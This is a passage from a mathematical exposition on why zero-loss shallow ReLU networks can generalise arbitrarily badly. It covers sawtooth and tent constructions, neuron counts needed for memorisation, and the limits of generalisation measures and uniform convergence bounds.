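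If a hyperplane has positive probability, a steeper network may not have higher risk. In the earlier example with training inputs (±0.5, ±0.5) and direction $u=(1,2)/\sqrt5$, the line $x_1+2x_2=1.5$ is perpendicular to $u$ and passes through the training input (0.5, 0.5). The sawtooth therefore outputs that point's label along the whole line, however steep the sawtooth is. If all test inputs lie on this line, making the network steeper does not raise its risk.

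Choosing a different direction u solves the problem. For any given test input x other than $x_i$, a randomly drawn u is perpendicular to $x-x_i$ with probability zero, as with pairs of training inputs. Averaging over test inputs shows that, for almost every u, the test distribution puts no probability on the hyperplanes except at the training inputs. One can therefore draw u at random without knowing the test distribution.

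Probability on the training inputs is a real exception, because every zero-loss network is correct there. Suppose a test input is an exact copy of a training input with probability q and is otherwise uniform on [−1, 1]. No zero-loss network can then be wrong on more than a share 1 − q of test inputs. In the two-point example the risk becomes

$$(1-q)\,\frac{t^2}{12},$$

which still has no upper limit unless q = 1. Even with q = 0.99 and t = 2,000,000, it is about 3.3 billion. The claim fails completely only if the training set contains every input that can occur. For instance, three yes-or-no coordinates have eight possible combinations, and a network that fits all eight exactly has zero risk. If the training set contains only seven, the error on the eighth can be as large as one likes.

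### Losses with a ceiling

Unlike squared error, many losses have an upper limit. The usual classification loss is 1 for a wrong category and 0 for a right one, so the risk is at most 1. Joshi and colleagues point out that only the sign of the output affects this loss, which makes the height of a spike largely irrelevant.

The height of a sawtooth also makes little difference to classification. Suppose the five-neuron network has to predict whether x is positive or negative, and the sign of its output is the prediction. Apart from tiny stretches near the training points, it is wrong between −0.8 and −0.4 and between 0.4 and 0.8, which is 40% of the interval. It is right on the other 60%, even though its output there can be off by a million. A steeper slope barely changes these percentages.

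Cutting off large outputs has a similar effect. In the two-point example with t = 2,000,000, replacing every output above 1 with 1 and every output below −1 with −1 reduces the squared risk from 333 billion to about 4/3. This is still four times the risk of always predicting zero, but well below 7/3, the highest risk possible with outputs between −1 and 1. Under a bounded loss, "arbitrarily badly" can mean at most that the risk comes close to its maximum. Large outputs alone do not guarantee this, because the risk also depends on the direction of the errors.

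### Lebesgue measure over the weights

The 99% in Heiss and colleagues' footnote is a share of inputs for one network, not a share of networks or weight settings. Lebesgue measure applies to weights too, since a network with k weights and biases is a point in k-dimensional space. For example, *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that the networks outside "general position", a condition that excludes coincidental alignments between neurons, have measure zero in that space. The claim about bad zero-loss networks includes no statement about their measure in weight space.

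Even if infinitely many zero-loss networks generalise badly, they need not make up a large share of all zero-loss networks, because infinitely many others can generalise well. For networks with many layers, *Generalization Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization on Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Nets* (2021) proves that a sufficiently large architecture has infinitely many loss-minimising networks that generalise well.

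## Why does the number of neurons matter?

The sawtooth construction uses one neuron per training point, so N neurons are enough. A count of equations and unknowns explains why this number appears in the claim. Hold the hidden layer fixed, so that only the output weights and the output bias can change, and write $h_k(x)=\max(0,\,v_k\cdot x+b_k)$ for the output of neuron k. The network fits the training set exactly when

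$$c+w_1h_1(x_i)+\dots+w_nh_n(x_i)=y_i\qquad\text{for } i=1,\dots,N.$$

Each $h_k(x_i)$ is a known number, so these are N linear equations in the n + 1 unknowns $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and $c$. If n ≥ N, there are more unknowns than equations, so some non-zero change to the unknowns does not change the network's output at any training point. We call such a change a free direction.

A free direction stays free when we multiply it by any number t. Every zero-loss network with n ≥ N therefore lies on an infinite straight line of zero-loss networks in weight space. Networks on this line compute $f(x)+t\,g(x)$, where g is the function that the free direction adds, and g is zero at every training point.

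In the two-point example, the two neurons output 0.5 and 0 at the left training input and 1.5 and 0.5 at the right one. The equations are

$$0.5\,w_1+c=-0.5,\qquad 1.5\,w_1+0.5\,w_2+c=0.5.$$

The true function corresponds to $(w_1,w_2,c)=(1,0,-1)$. The free direction is $(1,-2,-0.5)$, which changes the first output by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the second by 1.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 0. With two equations and three unknowns there is no other free direction apart from multiples of this one, so the solutions are exactly

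$$(1,0,-1)+t\,(1,-2,-0.5).$$

These are the networks $f_t$, and the added function is $g(x)=0.5-|x|$.

### Free directions that do no harm

Having more neurons than training points guarantees a line of weight settings, but not that the networks on it generalise badly. If a layer contains two identical neurons, raising one output weight and lowering the other by the same amount is a free direction, and g is zero everywhere. In a milder case, the ramp and the peak through (0, 0) and (1, 1), the free direction changes only the second output weight, and every network on the line is correct between the two points.

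Wherever g(x) is not zero, $|f(x)+t\,g(x)|$ grows without limit as t grows. The share of the cube where this value stays below K therefore shrinks towards the share where g is zero. If that share is less than 1%, a free direction leads to the 99% statement of Heiss and colleagues.

In one dimension, a hidden layer has this property if it has one kink at −1 and one at the midpoint of each gap between neighbouring training inputs, with each of the N neurons active to the right of its kink. The free direction then adds a sawtooth with slopes 1 and −1 that is zero on the interval only at the training inputs. This layer can fit any labels, so starting from a zero-loss network and increasing t gives a second proof of the one-dimensional claim. The kinks stay fixed in this proof, whereas in the earlier construction they shifted slightly with the slope.

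An arbitrary hidden layer may not fit the data, even with n ≥ N. Suppose we draw each neuron in the two-point example at random, with its kink uniform on [−1, 1] and an equal chance of facing left or right. Each neuron is off at both training inputs with probability 1/4. If all n neurons are off at both inputs, the network outputs c at both and cannot match two different labels. This happens with probability $4^{-n}$, which is one in 16 for two neurons and about one in a million for ten. Heiss and colleagues prove that a random layer of at least N neurons fits the data with probability 1 under a condition that the smooth logistic function typically satisfies. ReLU layers of finite size often lack this guarantee, they add, though the probability of an exact fit tends to 1 as n grows. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, attribute the difference to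 the flat part of the ReLU function, where distinct inputs produce the same output.

Some layer of N neurons can always fit the N training points, and a short proof of this doesn't rely on kinks. The outputs of each possible neuron at the training points form a vector with N entries. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, observe that these vectors span the whole N-dimensional space for any activation function that is not a polynomial. Any spanning set contains a basis of N vectors, so the N neurons corresponding to a basis can produce every possible set of labels. The output bias is then one more unknown than the fit needs, and it supplies the free direction.

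### Counting all the weights

If the hidden layer can change too, more settings of the network give zero loss. A shallow network has n(d + 2) + 1 weights and biases. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) shows that when this number exceeds the number of training points, the zero-loss settings usually form a smooth surface whose dimension is the number of weights and biases minus the number of training points. The two-point example has seven weights and biases, so the surface around its networks has five dimensions. Two of them come from rescaling the neurons, which leaves the function unchanged, and the free direction is a third.

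*A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) shows that this set is connected when there are at least N + 1 neurons, so a continuous path of zero-loss networks joins any two zero-loss networks, whether they generalise well or badly. The result applies to networks with no output bias and an activation function that is strictly increasing and takes every real value. This includes leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope where ReLU is flat, but not ReLU itself. Among N + 1 neurons, the outputs of one at the training points are a linear combination of the others' outputs. Its output weight can therefore shrink to zero while the other output weights compensate, after which its input weights can change freely without affecting the loss.

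With N neurons the set can be disconnected, but Nguyen's counterexample requires at least as many network outputs as neurons, so it does not settle whether this can happen in the single-output networks considered here.

However, having more weights than training points is not enough to make bad networks possible. A network with one input coordinate and three neurons has ten weights and biases, twice as many as are needed to fit five training points. But if those points are evenly spaced, the network cannot have zero loss and still be wrong almost everywhere.

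### Two neurons too few

With one input coordinate, the graph of a network with n neurons has at most n kinks. *Best free knot linear spline approximation and its application to neural networks* (2024) points out that there may be fewer inside the interval, since kinks can coincide or fall outside it.

N training inputs have N − 1 gaps between them. If n ≤ N − 2, there are more gaps than kinks, so at least one gap contains no kink. The network is a straight line across that gap, and because it has zero loss, the line joins the two labels at its ends and its output stays between them. For the inputs −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, each gap fills 20% of [−1, 1]. If the labels are between −1 and 1, the output of every zero-loss network with three neurons is also between −1 and 1 on at least 20% of the interval, however large its weights are.

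In general, a zero-loss network with n neurons and N training points is a straight line across at least N − 1 − n of the N − 1 gaps between neighbouring points. With 100 neurons and 1,000 training points, it is a straight line across at least 899 of the 999 gaps.

Heiss and colleagues remark that for n ≤ N − 2 the network with the lowest training loss can be unique, though it may still overfit noise. A small case is the three points (−0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 1.5) with one neuron. A single neuron gives a graph with one sloping side and one flat side. The only such graph through all three points rises through the first two with slope 2 and turns flat at x = 0.25:

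$$f(x)=1.5-2\max(0,\;0.25-x).$$

Rescaling the neuron gives other weights but the same function, so there is no second zero-loss function, good or bad.

Small networks also fail to fit some data. Yun and colleagues space N points evenly along a line and give them labels that alternate between −1 and 1. A piecewise linear function needs at least N − 1 pieces to pass through them, and a network with n neurons has at most n + 1 pieces along the line, so no network with n ≤ N − 3 can fit these points. The argument works for any number of input coordinates because the points lie on a line.

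### One neuron fewer can be enough

The pigeonhole argument does not cover n = N − 1, which allows one kink in each gap between training points. The sawtooth with slopes M and −M still needs N neurons, because kinks of size 2M cannot produce the slope of its first piece. With slopes of unequal magnitude, N − 1 neurons can be enough.

Take the same five inputs, let every label be 0, and give the five pieces the slopes M, −2M, M, −M and M. Neighbouring lines cross at −8/15, −4/15, 1/5 and 3/5, where the slope changes by −3M, 3M, −2M and 2M. The two outer neurons face left, meaning that they are on to the left of their kinks:

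$$\begin{aligned}f(x)=-2M&-3M\max\!\big(0,-\tfrac{8}{15}-x\big)+3M\max\!\big(0,x+\tfrac{4}{15}\big)\\&-2M\max\!\big(0,x-\tfrac15\big)+2M\max\!\big(0,\tfrac35-x\big).\end{aligned}$$

To the left of all four kinks, only the outer neurons are on, and their slopes of 3M and −2M add up to M as required. The table gives each neuron's contribution at the training inputs, as a multiple of M.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Bias | Output |
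|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | −2 | 0 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 3.2 | −1.2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Every linear piece has a slope of at least M in absolute value, so the output lies between −K and K only within a distance K/M of a training input. For M = 5,000,000, the output's absolute value exceeds 9999 on more than 99% of the interval.

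A free direction exists because the kinks are chosen to make the five equations dependent. Counting alone would not guarantee one, since the four output weights and the bias give five unknowns. For nonzero labels, the kinks shift slightly, as in the sawtooth, while the slopes and output weights stay the same.

The same idea works for every N ≥ 4. The slopes are 2M, −M, M, −M and so on, alternating to the end, and only the third neuron faces left. The slope changes by −2M at its kink, so this neuron alone produces the slope 2M to the left of all the kinks. Projecting the inputs onto a direction u extends the construction to inputs with several coordinates.

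With one input coordinate and N = 2 or 3 training points, N − 1 neurons are too few. For N = 2, the single neuron is flat on one side of its kink, so its output between the two points cannot leave the range of their labels. For N = 3, with one neuron's kink in each gap, either some piece of the output is flat or the middle slope is the sum of the outer two. A sawtooth needs a middle slope with the opposite sign to both outer slopes, so neither case produces one. In one dimension, the smallest sufficient number of neurons is therefore N for up to three points and N − 1 for four or more.

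### With many input coordinates, far fewer neurons are enough

With two coordinates, a single neuron can do what takes two neurons in the two-point example. Write an input as (p, q), let the true function be $f^*(p,q)=p$, and let the training inputs be (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0). The network

$$f_t(p,q)=-(1+|t|)+\max(0,\;p+tq+1+|t|)$$

has one neuron, which is on over the whole square $[-1,1]^2$. There the network equals p + tq, so it fits both points for every t, and its error is tq. With t = 1,000,000, the output exceeds 9999 in absolute value on 99.0001% of the square. For uniformly distributed test inputs the risk is $t^2/3$.

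An always-active neuron with an output bias can produce any affine function, which is a weighted sum of the d input coordinates plus a constant. Such a function has d + 1 adjustable numbers. Suppose that N ≤ d and the training inputs are affinely independent, so that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. Then some affine function fits the labels, and some non-zero affine function g is zero at all N inputs. Because g is zero only on one hyperplane, adding a large multiple of it to the fitted function leaves the training outputs unchanged but makes the output huge on almost the whole cube. CIFAR10 images have 3,072 coordinates, so one neuron can fit up to 3,072 affinely independent images exactly and be wrong by any chosen amount on almost every other input.

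For more points than coordinates, Bubeck and colleagues fit arbitrary real labels with $4\lceil N/d\rceil$ ReLU neurons, where the brackets mean rounding up. They assume general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than d of the inputs. Their construction deals with d points at a time:

1. Draw the hyperplane through d of the training inputs. By assumption it contains no others.
2. Take two neurons with nearly equal input weights and divide the difference of their outputs by a small number. Except very close to a hyperplane, the result is zero on one side of it and a linear function v·x on the other.
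3. Subtract a slightly shifted copy, which uses two more neurons. The function v·x now survives only in a thin slab around the hyperplane.
4. Choose v so that v·x equals the label at each of the d inputs. This means solving d equations in d unknowns.

The sum over all groups fits every training point and is zero outside the slabs. Its predictions there are useless but not arbitrarily bad, because the error is only as large as the true function.

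Adding one more neuron is enough to make generalisation arbitrarily bad. The extra neuron is always active and computes a very steep affine function. The other $4\lceil N/d\rceil$ neurons fit the labels minus this function at the training points, so the full network still fits the labels exactly. Outside the slabs, which can be arbitrarily thin, the network equals the steep affine function, whose output is huge on almost the whole cube.

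For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, with one number as the label, this takes 4 × 17 + 1 = 69 neurons if the images are in general position. Yun and colleagues note that adding a little random noise to the inputs puts any data set in general position with probability 1. So n ≥ N is sufficient for arbitrarily bad zero-loss networks but not necessary, and when the inputs have many coordinates, N can be several hundred times the number of neurons needed.

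### How few neurons can fit the data?

Zero-loss networks that generalise arbitrarily badly can exist only if the network is large enough to fit the training data. Research on memorisation studies how large that is, and the number depends on whether size is measured in neurons or weights. Zhang and colleagues use 2N + d weights to fit any labels on any N distinct inputs: N output weights, N biases and one set of d input weights that all N neurons share. Bubeck and colleagues cite this result as a bound of 2N + d neurons, but 2N + d is the number of weights.

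The neurons in Zhang and colleagues' network all project the input onto the same direction. Letting their input weights differ reduces the number of neurons needed by a factor of roughly d. Bubeck and colleagues trace the idea to Eric Baum, who showed in 1988 that about N/d neurons can fit labels of 0 or 1 when each neuron outputs one of two values. Yun and colleagues extend it to ReLU neurons and several categories, and calculate that 106 neurons in one hidden layer can memorise the ten-class labels of CIFAR10. *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations* (Madden and Thrampoulidis, 2023) proves that, for almost all activation functions other than ReLU, n neurons can in general memorise at least about nd/2 points, which is within a factor of about two of the best possible.

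Much smaller shallow networks cannot fit arbitrary real labels. A network with fewer weights and biases than training points can fit only a volume-zero set of label combinations. For CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training points, this rules out a network with 16 neurons, which has 49,185 weights and biases, but not one with 17.

Extra layers further reduce the number of neurons needed. Yun and colleagues fit any N distinct inputs with two hidden layers of about $2\sqrt N$ ReLU neurons each, although the number of weights still exceeds N. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) reviews the corresponding weight counts. Fitting arbitrary real labels requires at least on the order of N weights at any depth. If the labels come from a finite list and the inputs keep a minimum distance from each other, deep networks can fit them with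 roughly $\sqrt N$ weights, up to logarithmic factors, by packing many labels into the binary digits of a single weight and using later layers to read them out.

### Very small networks and nearly zero loss

Heiss and colleagues also consider networks with n far below N/d. They write that such networks would overfit less severely but could not approximate arbitrary functions or reach a low training loss. The weight count supports this for arbitrary labels, but noiseless labels from a simple true function are an exception. For example, one neuron can fit 100 points of $f^*(x)=x$ exactly, and it is then correct everywhere between the first and last points.

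A network can also generalise badly when its training loss is slightly above zero. By the universal approximation theorem, a shallow network with enough neurons can come within any distance $\eta > 0$ of any continuous function on the cube. Some continuous functions pass through every training point and are enormous almost everywhere else. A network within $\eta$ of such a function has a training loss of at most $\eta^2$ and is also enormous almost everywhere else. Heiss and colleagues conclude that large networks can behave arbitrarily badly between the training points even when the training loss is arbitrarily low.

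The theorem doesn't give the number of neurons needed, but in one dimension the pigeonhole argument gives a lower limit. If the average squared error is at most ε, no training point is off by more than $\sqrt{N\varepsilon}$. With n ≤ N − 2, the network is still a straight line across some gap, so its output there exceeds the largest label by at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon}$. Allowing a small loss instead of zero therefore doesn't make the construction work with two fewer neurons than training points.

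## Can the network be wrong in a chosen way?

A sawtooth network makes enormous errors, but its construction does not control their direction. As a classifier, the five-neuron sawtooth still gets the sign right on 60% of the interval. A different construction gives, for any continuous function g, a zero-loss network that stays close to g on almost the whole cube. If g is the negative of the true function, the network classifies every training point correctly and almost every other input wrongly.

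### Correcting a network with tents

For any tolerance η > 0, the universal approximation theorem gives a shallow network h that stays within η of the function g everywhere on $[-1,1]^d$. At the training input $x_i$, h differs from the label by $r_i=y_i-h(x_i)$. The remaining task is to correct h at the N training inputs while changing it as little as possible elsewhere.

Choose a direction u along which the training inputs have different positions $p_i=u\cdot x_i$, and a half-width δ smaller than half the smallest distance between two positions. The three-neuron spike described earlier, with height 1, half-width δ and $u\cdot x$ in place of x, then gives a tent $T_i$ centred on each $p_i$. The tent has height 1 at $x_i$ and is zero wherever $u\cdot x$ differs from $p_i$ by δ or more, which includes all the other training inputs. The network

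$$f(x)=h(x)+\sum_{i=1}^N r_i\,T_i(x)$$

therefore fits every label exactly. Outside the N slabs where a tent is above zero, f equals h and stays within η of g. By the bound on slices of the cube, these slabs fill at most a share $\sqrt2\,N\delta$ of it. For five training points and δ = 0.001, that is about 0.7%.

Haas and colleagues added spikes like these tents to a function that approximates the true one, but the tents fit the training data just as well when added to an inaccurate one.

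In the two-point example, where $f^*(x)=x$, let g(x) = −x. One neuron computes g exactly on the interval, as $1-\max(0,x+1)$, so no approximation is necessary. Its output is 0.5 at the left training input and −0.5 at the right one, so the corrections are −1 and +1:

$$f(x)=-x-T_1(x)+T_2(x).$$

This network has seven neurons. With δ = 0.01, its output has the right sign only within about 0.005 of a training input, and the wrong sign on about 99% of the interval. The largest output weight is 200, whereas the two-neuron network that exceeded 9999 on 99% of the interval had an output weight of −4,000,000.

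Other choices of g make the network fail in other ways. The table shows the limits as the tents narrow, for test inputs distributed uniformly over [−1, 1].

| g(x) | Squared risk | Share of inputs with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 1/3 | none, because the output has no sign |
| −x | 4/3 | 100% |
| 10,000 | about 100 million | 50% |

The last row is a blow-up like the sawtooth's. It has by far the largest squared risk, but as a classifier it is no worse than guessing.

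The third row extends to any problem where the category of an input is the sign of a continuous function $f^*$, by setting g = −$f^*$. Outside the slabs, f then has the wrong sign wherever $|f^*|$ is larger than η. If the test distribution has a density and $f^*$ is zero with probability zero, shrinking η and δ brings the error rate as close to 100% as one likes.

Narrow tents need large weights. Yu and colleagues prove that if all weights must lie between −1 and 1 and the two categories are at least a fixed distance apart, then with enough data and width, every minimiser of the cross-entropy loss (the usual training loss for classification) is accurate.

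### How many neurons the choice of g costs

If h has m neurons, the corrected network has m + 3N. Unlike the sawtooth, this construction doesn't work for every n ≥ N, because a complicated g may need a large m. But −$f^*$ needs no more neurons than $f^*$. If a shallow network computes $f^*$, reversing the signs of its output weights and output bias makes it compute −$f^*$.

When inputs have many coordinates, the corrections $r_i$ need fewer than 3N neurons. The slabs of Bubeck and colleagues can produce the corrections just as they produced the labels. For the CIFAR10 training images, if they are in general position, this reduces the number of neurons needed for the corrections from 150,000 to 68.

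### Why the corrections run along slabs

A tent over $x_i$ also changes the output along a whole slab through the cube. A bump confined to a small ball around $x_i$ would change less of the output, but with two or more input coordinates, a network with a single hidden layer cannot produce one. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) gives a short proof based on how the network's slope changes at a kink.

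When an input crosses the hyperplane where a neuron switches on or off, the network's gradient changes by a fixed vector, which is the same at every point of the hyperplane where no other such hyperplane crosses it. Suppose the network is zero outside some bounded region. If d ≥ 2, every hyperplane extends beyond that region, where the network is zero on both sides of it. The gradient doesn't change across the hyperplane there, so it doesn't change across the rest of the hyperplane either. This holds for every hyperplane, so the network has no kinks and is affine. An affine function that is zero outside a bounded region is zero everywhere.

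The argument fails with one input coordinate, because a kink is then a single point and has no distant part. The tents are therefore true bumps on a line but slabs in higher dimensions.

*Neural Network Approximation* proves that a continuous piecewise linear function with kinks on finitely many hyperplanes is a shallow network plus an affine function exactly when the change of slope is constant along each hyperplane. In the plane, the kinks of a shallow network therefore form full lines, and *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) uses this to rule out functions whose kinks lie on half-lines. A shallow network also can't represent a pyramid on a flat plain, because the pyramid's edges stop at its corners. Adding neurons doesn't help, since *Piecewise Linear Functions Representable with Infinite Width Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) extends the result to infinitely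 wide layers for bumps made of finitely many linear pieces.

Considering only the cube doesn't help much either, because every hyperplane that passes through the inside of the cube reaches its boundary. The same proof therefore rules out any bump that lies strictly inside it.

A shallow network can still approximate a bump. Some continuous function equals g outside small balls around the training inputs and passes through every label. A shallow network can approximate this function within η, and adding tents no higher than η then removes the remaining errors at the training points. The resulting network fits the data exactly and stays within 2η of g everywhere outside the balls, but it may need a very large number of neurons.

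### A bump from two hidden layers

With a second hidden layer, a bump needs only 2d + 1 neurons. Mücke and Steinwart (2019), in *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime*, the later version of *Global Minima of DNNs*, build their networks from such bumps. For a box that extends from $a_j$ to $b_j$ in coordinate j, one can use

$$Q(x)=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac1\varepsilon\sum_{j=1}^d\big[\max(0,a_j+\varepsilon-x_j)+\max(0,x_j-b_j+\varepsilon)\big]\Big).$$

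The first layer has two neurons per coordinate, one for each side of the box. If x is at least ε inside the box in every coordinate, all of these neurons output 0 and Q(x) = 1. If any coordinate lies outside the box, their sum is at least ε and Q(x) = 0. The outer maximum is the single neuron in the second layer, and it makes Q zero everywhere outside the box, which a plain sum of first-layer neurons cannot do.

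Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that two hidden layers can compute every continuous piecewise linear function exactly, for any number of input coordinates, so no bump needs a third hidden layer.

### Learning the truth and reversing it

Building the tent network with g = −$f^*$ requires knowing the true function, but Mücke and Steinwart use only the training data to construct a network that converges to −$f^*$. They assume that the labels lie between −1 and 1. The labels may be noisy, in which case $f^*(x)$ is the expected label at x.

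The construction starts with a histogram, which divides the cube into cells of side s and predicts the average training label in each cell. As N grows, s has to shrink, but slowly enough that $Ns^d$ tends to infinity and the averages become reliable. The histogram is then consistent, meaning its risk tends to the best possible risk.

A histogram does not usually fit the training labels, so Mücke and Steinwart alter it. They place a small cube of half-width at most ρ around each training input and change the prediction inside it to the training label. This gives zero training loss whatever the histogram predicts elsewhere, as long as no input appears with two different labels. Outside the cubes, the good predictor keeps the histogram's prediction, while the bad predictor reverses its sign.

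The small cubes must not cross the borders between cells. To ensure this, Mücke and Steinwart divide the width of a cell into N + 1 strips along each axis. The N training inputs cannot occupy all the strips, so at least one strip per axis is empty. Mücke and Steinwart then shift the grid so that the cell borders run through the middle of the empty strips.

The proof also needs the small cubes to have little probability in total. The 2021 revision relaxes their earlier assumption: the bound on the probability of a cube of half-width t can be any continuous, non-decreasing function φ(t) that is zero at t = 0, not only a constant times t. The N small cubes then have a total probability of at most Nφ(ρ), which tends to zero if ρ shrinks fast enough as N grows. The good predictor therefore converges to $f^*$ and the bad one to −$f^*$. The squared risk of −$f^*$ exceeds the best possible risk by

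$$\mathbb E\big[(-f^*(X)-f^*(X))^2\big]=4\,\mathbb E\big[f^*(X)^2\big],$$

four times the squared $L^2$ norm of $f^*$ under the test distribution. Always predicting zero exceeds it by only a quarter as much.

The assumption fails if some individual inputs have positive probability. In that case, Mücke and Steinwart change the histogram only at the training inputs. For every distribution, the bad predictor converges to the true value at inputs with positive probability and to the reversed value everywhere else.

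Replacing each cell and each small cube with a bump like Q turns the predictors into networks. There are at most N cells and N small cubes, so 4dN neurons in the first hidden layer and 2N in the second are enough, and larger networks can leave the extra neurons unused. For the same architecture and data, the theorem thus gives one zero-loss network whose risk tends to the best possible value and another whose risk tends to that of −$f^*$.

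The 2021 revision states this theorem under the condition that $\varphi(\rho)/\rho^d$ tends to zero. No distribution satisfies this condition, because about $1/\rho^d$ cubes of half-width ρ cover the input space, and their probabilities must add up to at least 1. The conclusion still holds for inputs with a bounded density, because the networks differ from the altered histograms only in strips of width ε along the borders of the cells and small cubes, and the total volume of these strips tends to zero if ε shrinks fast enough.

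More data makes the bad predictor more reliably wrong, because the histogram estimates $f^*$ more accurately before the sign is reversed. If $f^*$ changes at a limited rate, so that $|f^*(x)-f^*(x')|$ is at most a constant times the distance between x and x′, Mücke and Steinwart bound the distance of the good histogram from $f^*$ by a constant times

$$\sqrt{\ln N}\;N^{-1/(2+d)}$$

with high probability. The same bound holds for the distance of the bad histogram from −$f^*$. Apart from the logarithm, no method can learn such functions at a faster rate in general. Since the histogram part is arbitrary, zero-loss predictors with every intermediate quality exist as well.

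Explicit algorithms construct both networks in a number of steps proportional to $d^2N^2$, or to $dN\log N$ if the program stores only the non-zero connections. Mücke and Steinwart concede that these algorithms have no practical use. For a dataset the size of CIFAR10, the first hidden layer would have about 614 million neurons.

### Networks that output zero away from the data

*How Can Deep Neural Networks Fail Even with Global Optima?* (Guan, 2024) constructs zero-loss networks that output 0 except very close to the training inputs. In one example, the N = k² training inputs form a k × k grid covering the unit square. The label is −1 if the first coordinate is below 0.5 and +1 otherwise.

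The first hidden layer produces a ridge of height 1 along every column and every row of the grid. Where a column and a row cross, at a training input, the heights add up to 2. A neuron in the second layer subtracts a threshold β between 1 and 2 and sets negative values to zero, so only the tips at the crossings remain. Dividing by 2 − β restores them to height 1. One second-layer neuron does this for the columns labelled +1, and another does it for those labelled −1. As β approaches 2, the tips become narrower while the fit stays exact.

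Neighbouring ridges share kinks, so the first layer needs 2k + 1 neurons per axis. For k = 1,000, a network with 4,002 neurons in the first hidden layer and two in the second fits 1,000,000 training points. With β = 1.9, its output is non-zero on at most about 1% of the square.

The network can be this small because the data has two special features. The inputs form a complete grid, so 2,000 ridges have a million crossings. The labels depend only on the column, so a single second-layer neuron can serve half the grid. If the labels on the grid are arbitrary, Guan's construction needs k² second-layer neurons, one for each training point.

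The same features allow an even smaller network with only one hidden layer. All the points in a column have the same first coordinate and the same label, so a sawtooth along the first axis only has to fit 1,000 distinct points, which takes 1,000 neurons. The network fits the whole grid but can be arbitrarily wrong outside thin slabs along the columns. Guan's second layer shrinks the region of accurate predictions from columns to points.

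Guan also applies the idea to images of 3 × 3 pixels with grey levels from 0 to 255. An image is dark if all its pixels are below 128 and light if all are 128 or above. The training set contains every dark or light image whose grey levels are all even, about 36 quadrillion images. A network with 2,313 neurons in the first hidden layer and two in the second fits them all. But changing one pixel of a training image by one grey level can make the output zero, which leaves the image unclassified. The network correctly classifies only one in 512 of all dark and light images.

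More layers do not prevent this failure. A neuron in each extra layer can add a constant large enough to keep its input positive, so the ReLU passes the result on unchanged, and the output bias can then subtract the constant. One such neuron per layer is enough to reproduce the same bad function at any depth.

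## Can the training data separate good fits from bad ones?

Every zero-loss network has zero error on all N training points, so no score computed from those errors can distinguish an accurate network from a sawtooth. Changing the loss or giving some points more weight makes no difference.

A score that also uses the weights can distinguish a sawtooth from a gentle fit, because the sawtooth has enormous output weights. Whether the score ranks the two correctly depends on the true function, which the training points do not determine. In the two-point example, the straight line $f_0$ is the true function and the network $f_t$ has risk $t^2/12$. If $f_t$ were the true function instead, the labels would be the same but the two risks would swap. Any score computed from the networks and the training set ranks $f_0$ and $f_t$ the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Preferring the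 straight line is usually sensible, but that preference does not come from the data.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count the possibilities in a small case. Inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the training data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and exactly one in 19 of them takes any given value at 0. One is f(x) = x. Another is

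$$x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

where only the remainder after division by 19 counts, and its value at 0 is 9. The added product is zero at the three training inputs, like the function that a free direction adds to a network.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on every rule that estimates a classifier's error rate from the classifier and its training set. The limit depends on the VC dimension of the class of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of two labels. If the number of training points is at most half the VC dimension, every such rule is off by at least about 1/8 for at least 49% of the combinations of training algorithm and data distribution, even with noiseless labels. Shallow ReLU networks with n neurons can fit any labels on n inputs, so the result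 covers those with at least twice as many neurons as training points. Real problems are not an even sample of these combinations, so a rule may still work well for one algorithm on one kind of data. Gastpar and colleagues recommend looking for such rules.

### Guarantees that cover every network at once

If someone fixes a network before drawing the data, its training loss is an average over N independent examples and tends to be close to its risk. This reasoning fails for a trained network, because training selects it for its low loss on those same examples. Learning theory's usual remedy is uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between risk and training loss for a whole class G of networks at once. Writing R for risk and L for training loss, every network f in the class satisfies

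$$R(f)\le L(f)+\sup_{g\in G}\,\big[R(g)-L(g)\big].$$

The last term is the largest gap in the class. If it is small, any network in the class with a low training loss also has a low risk.

For shallow ReLU networks with n ≥ N, the largest gap under squared loss is infinite. Restricting G to zero-loss networks makes L(g) zero, but R(g) still has no upper limit if the test distribution has a density, so no guarantee that covers all these networks can bound their risk. Under the classification loss, networks with narrow tents can have error rates arbitrarily close to 100% if there are enough neurons, so such a guarantee is also uninformative.

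Sterkenburg and colleagues give the classical result that a class of classifiers has the uniform convergence property if and only if its capacity is finite, and that a smaller capacity gives a stronger guarantee. For two categories, the VC dimension measures this capacity. A network of fixed size has finite capacity, so a large enough training set gives a useful guarantee. But when n ≥ N, the class can still produce every labelling of the training inputs, so the training set is too small for such a guarantee.

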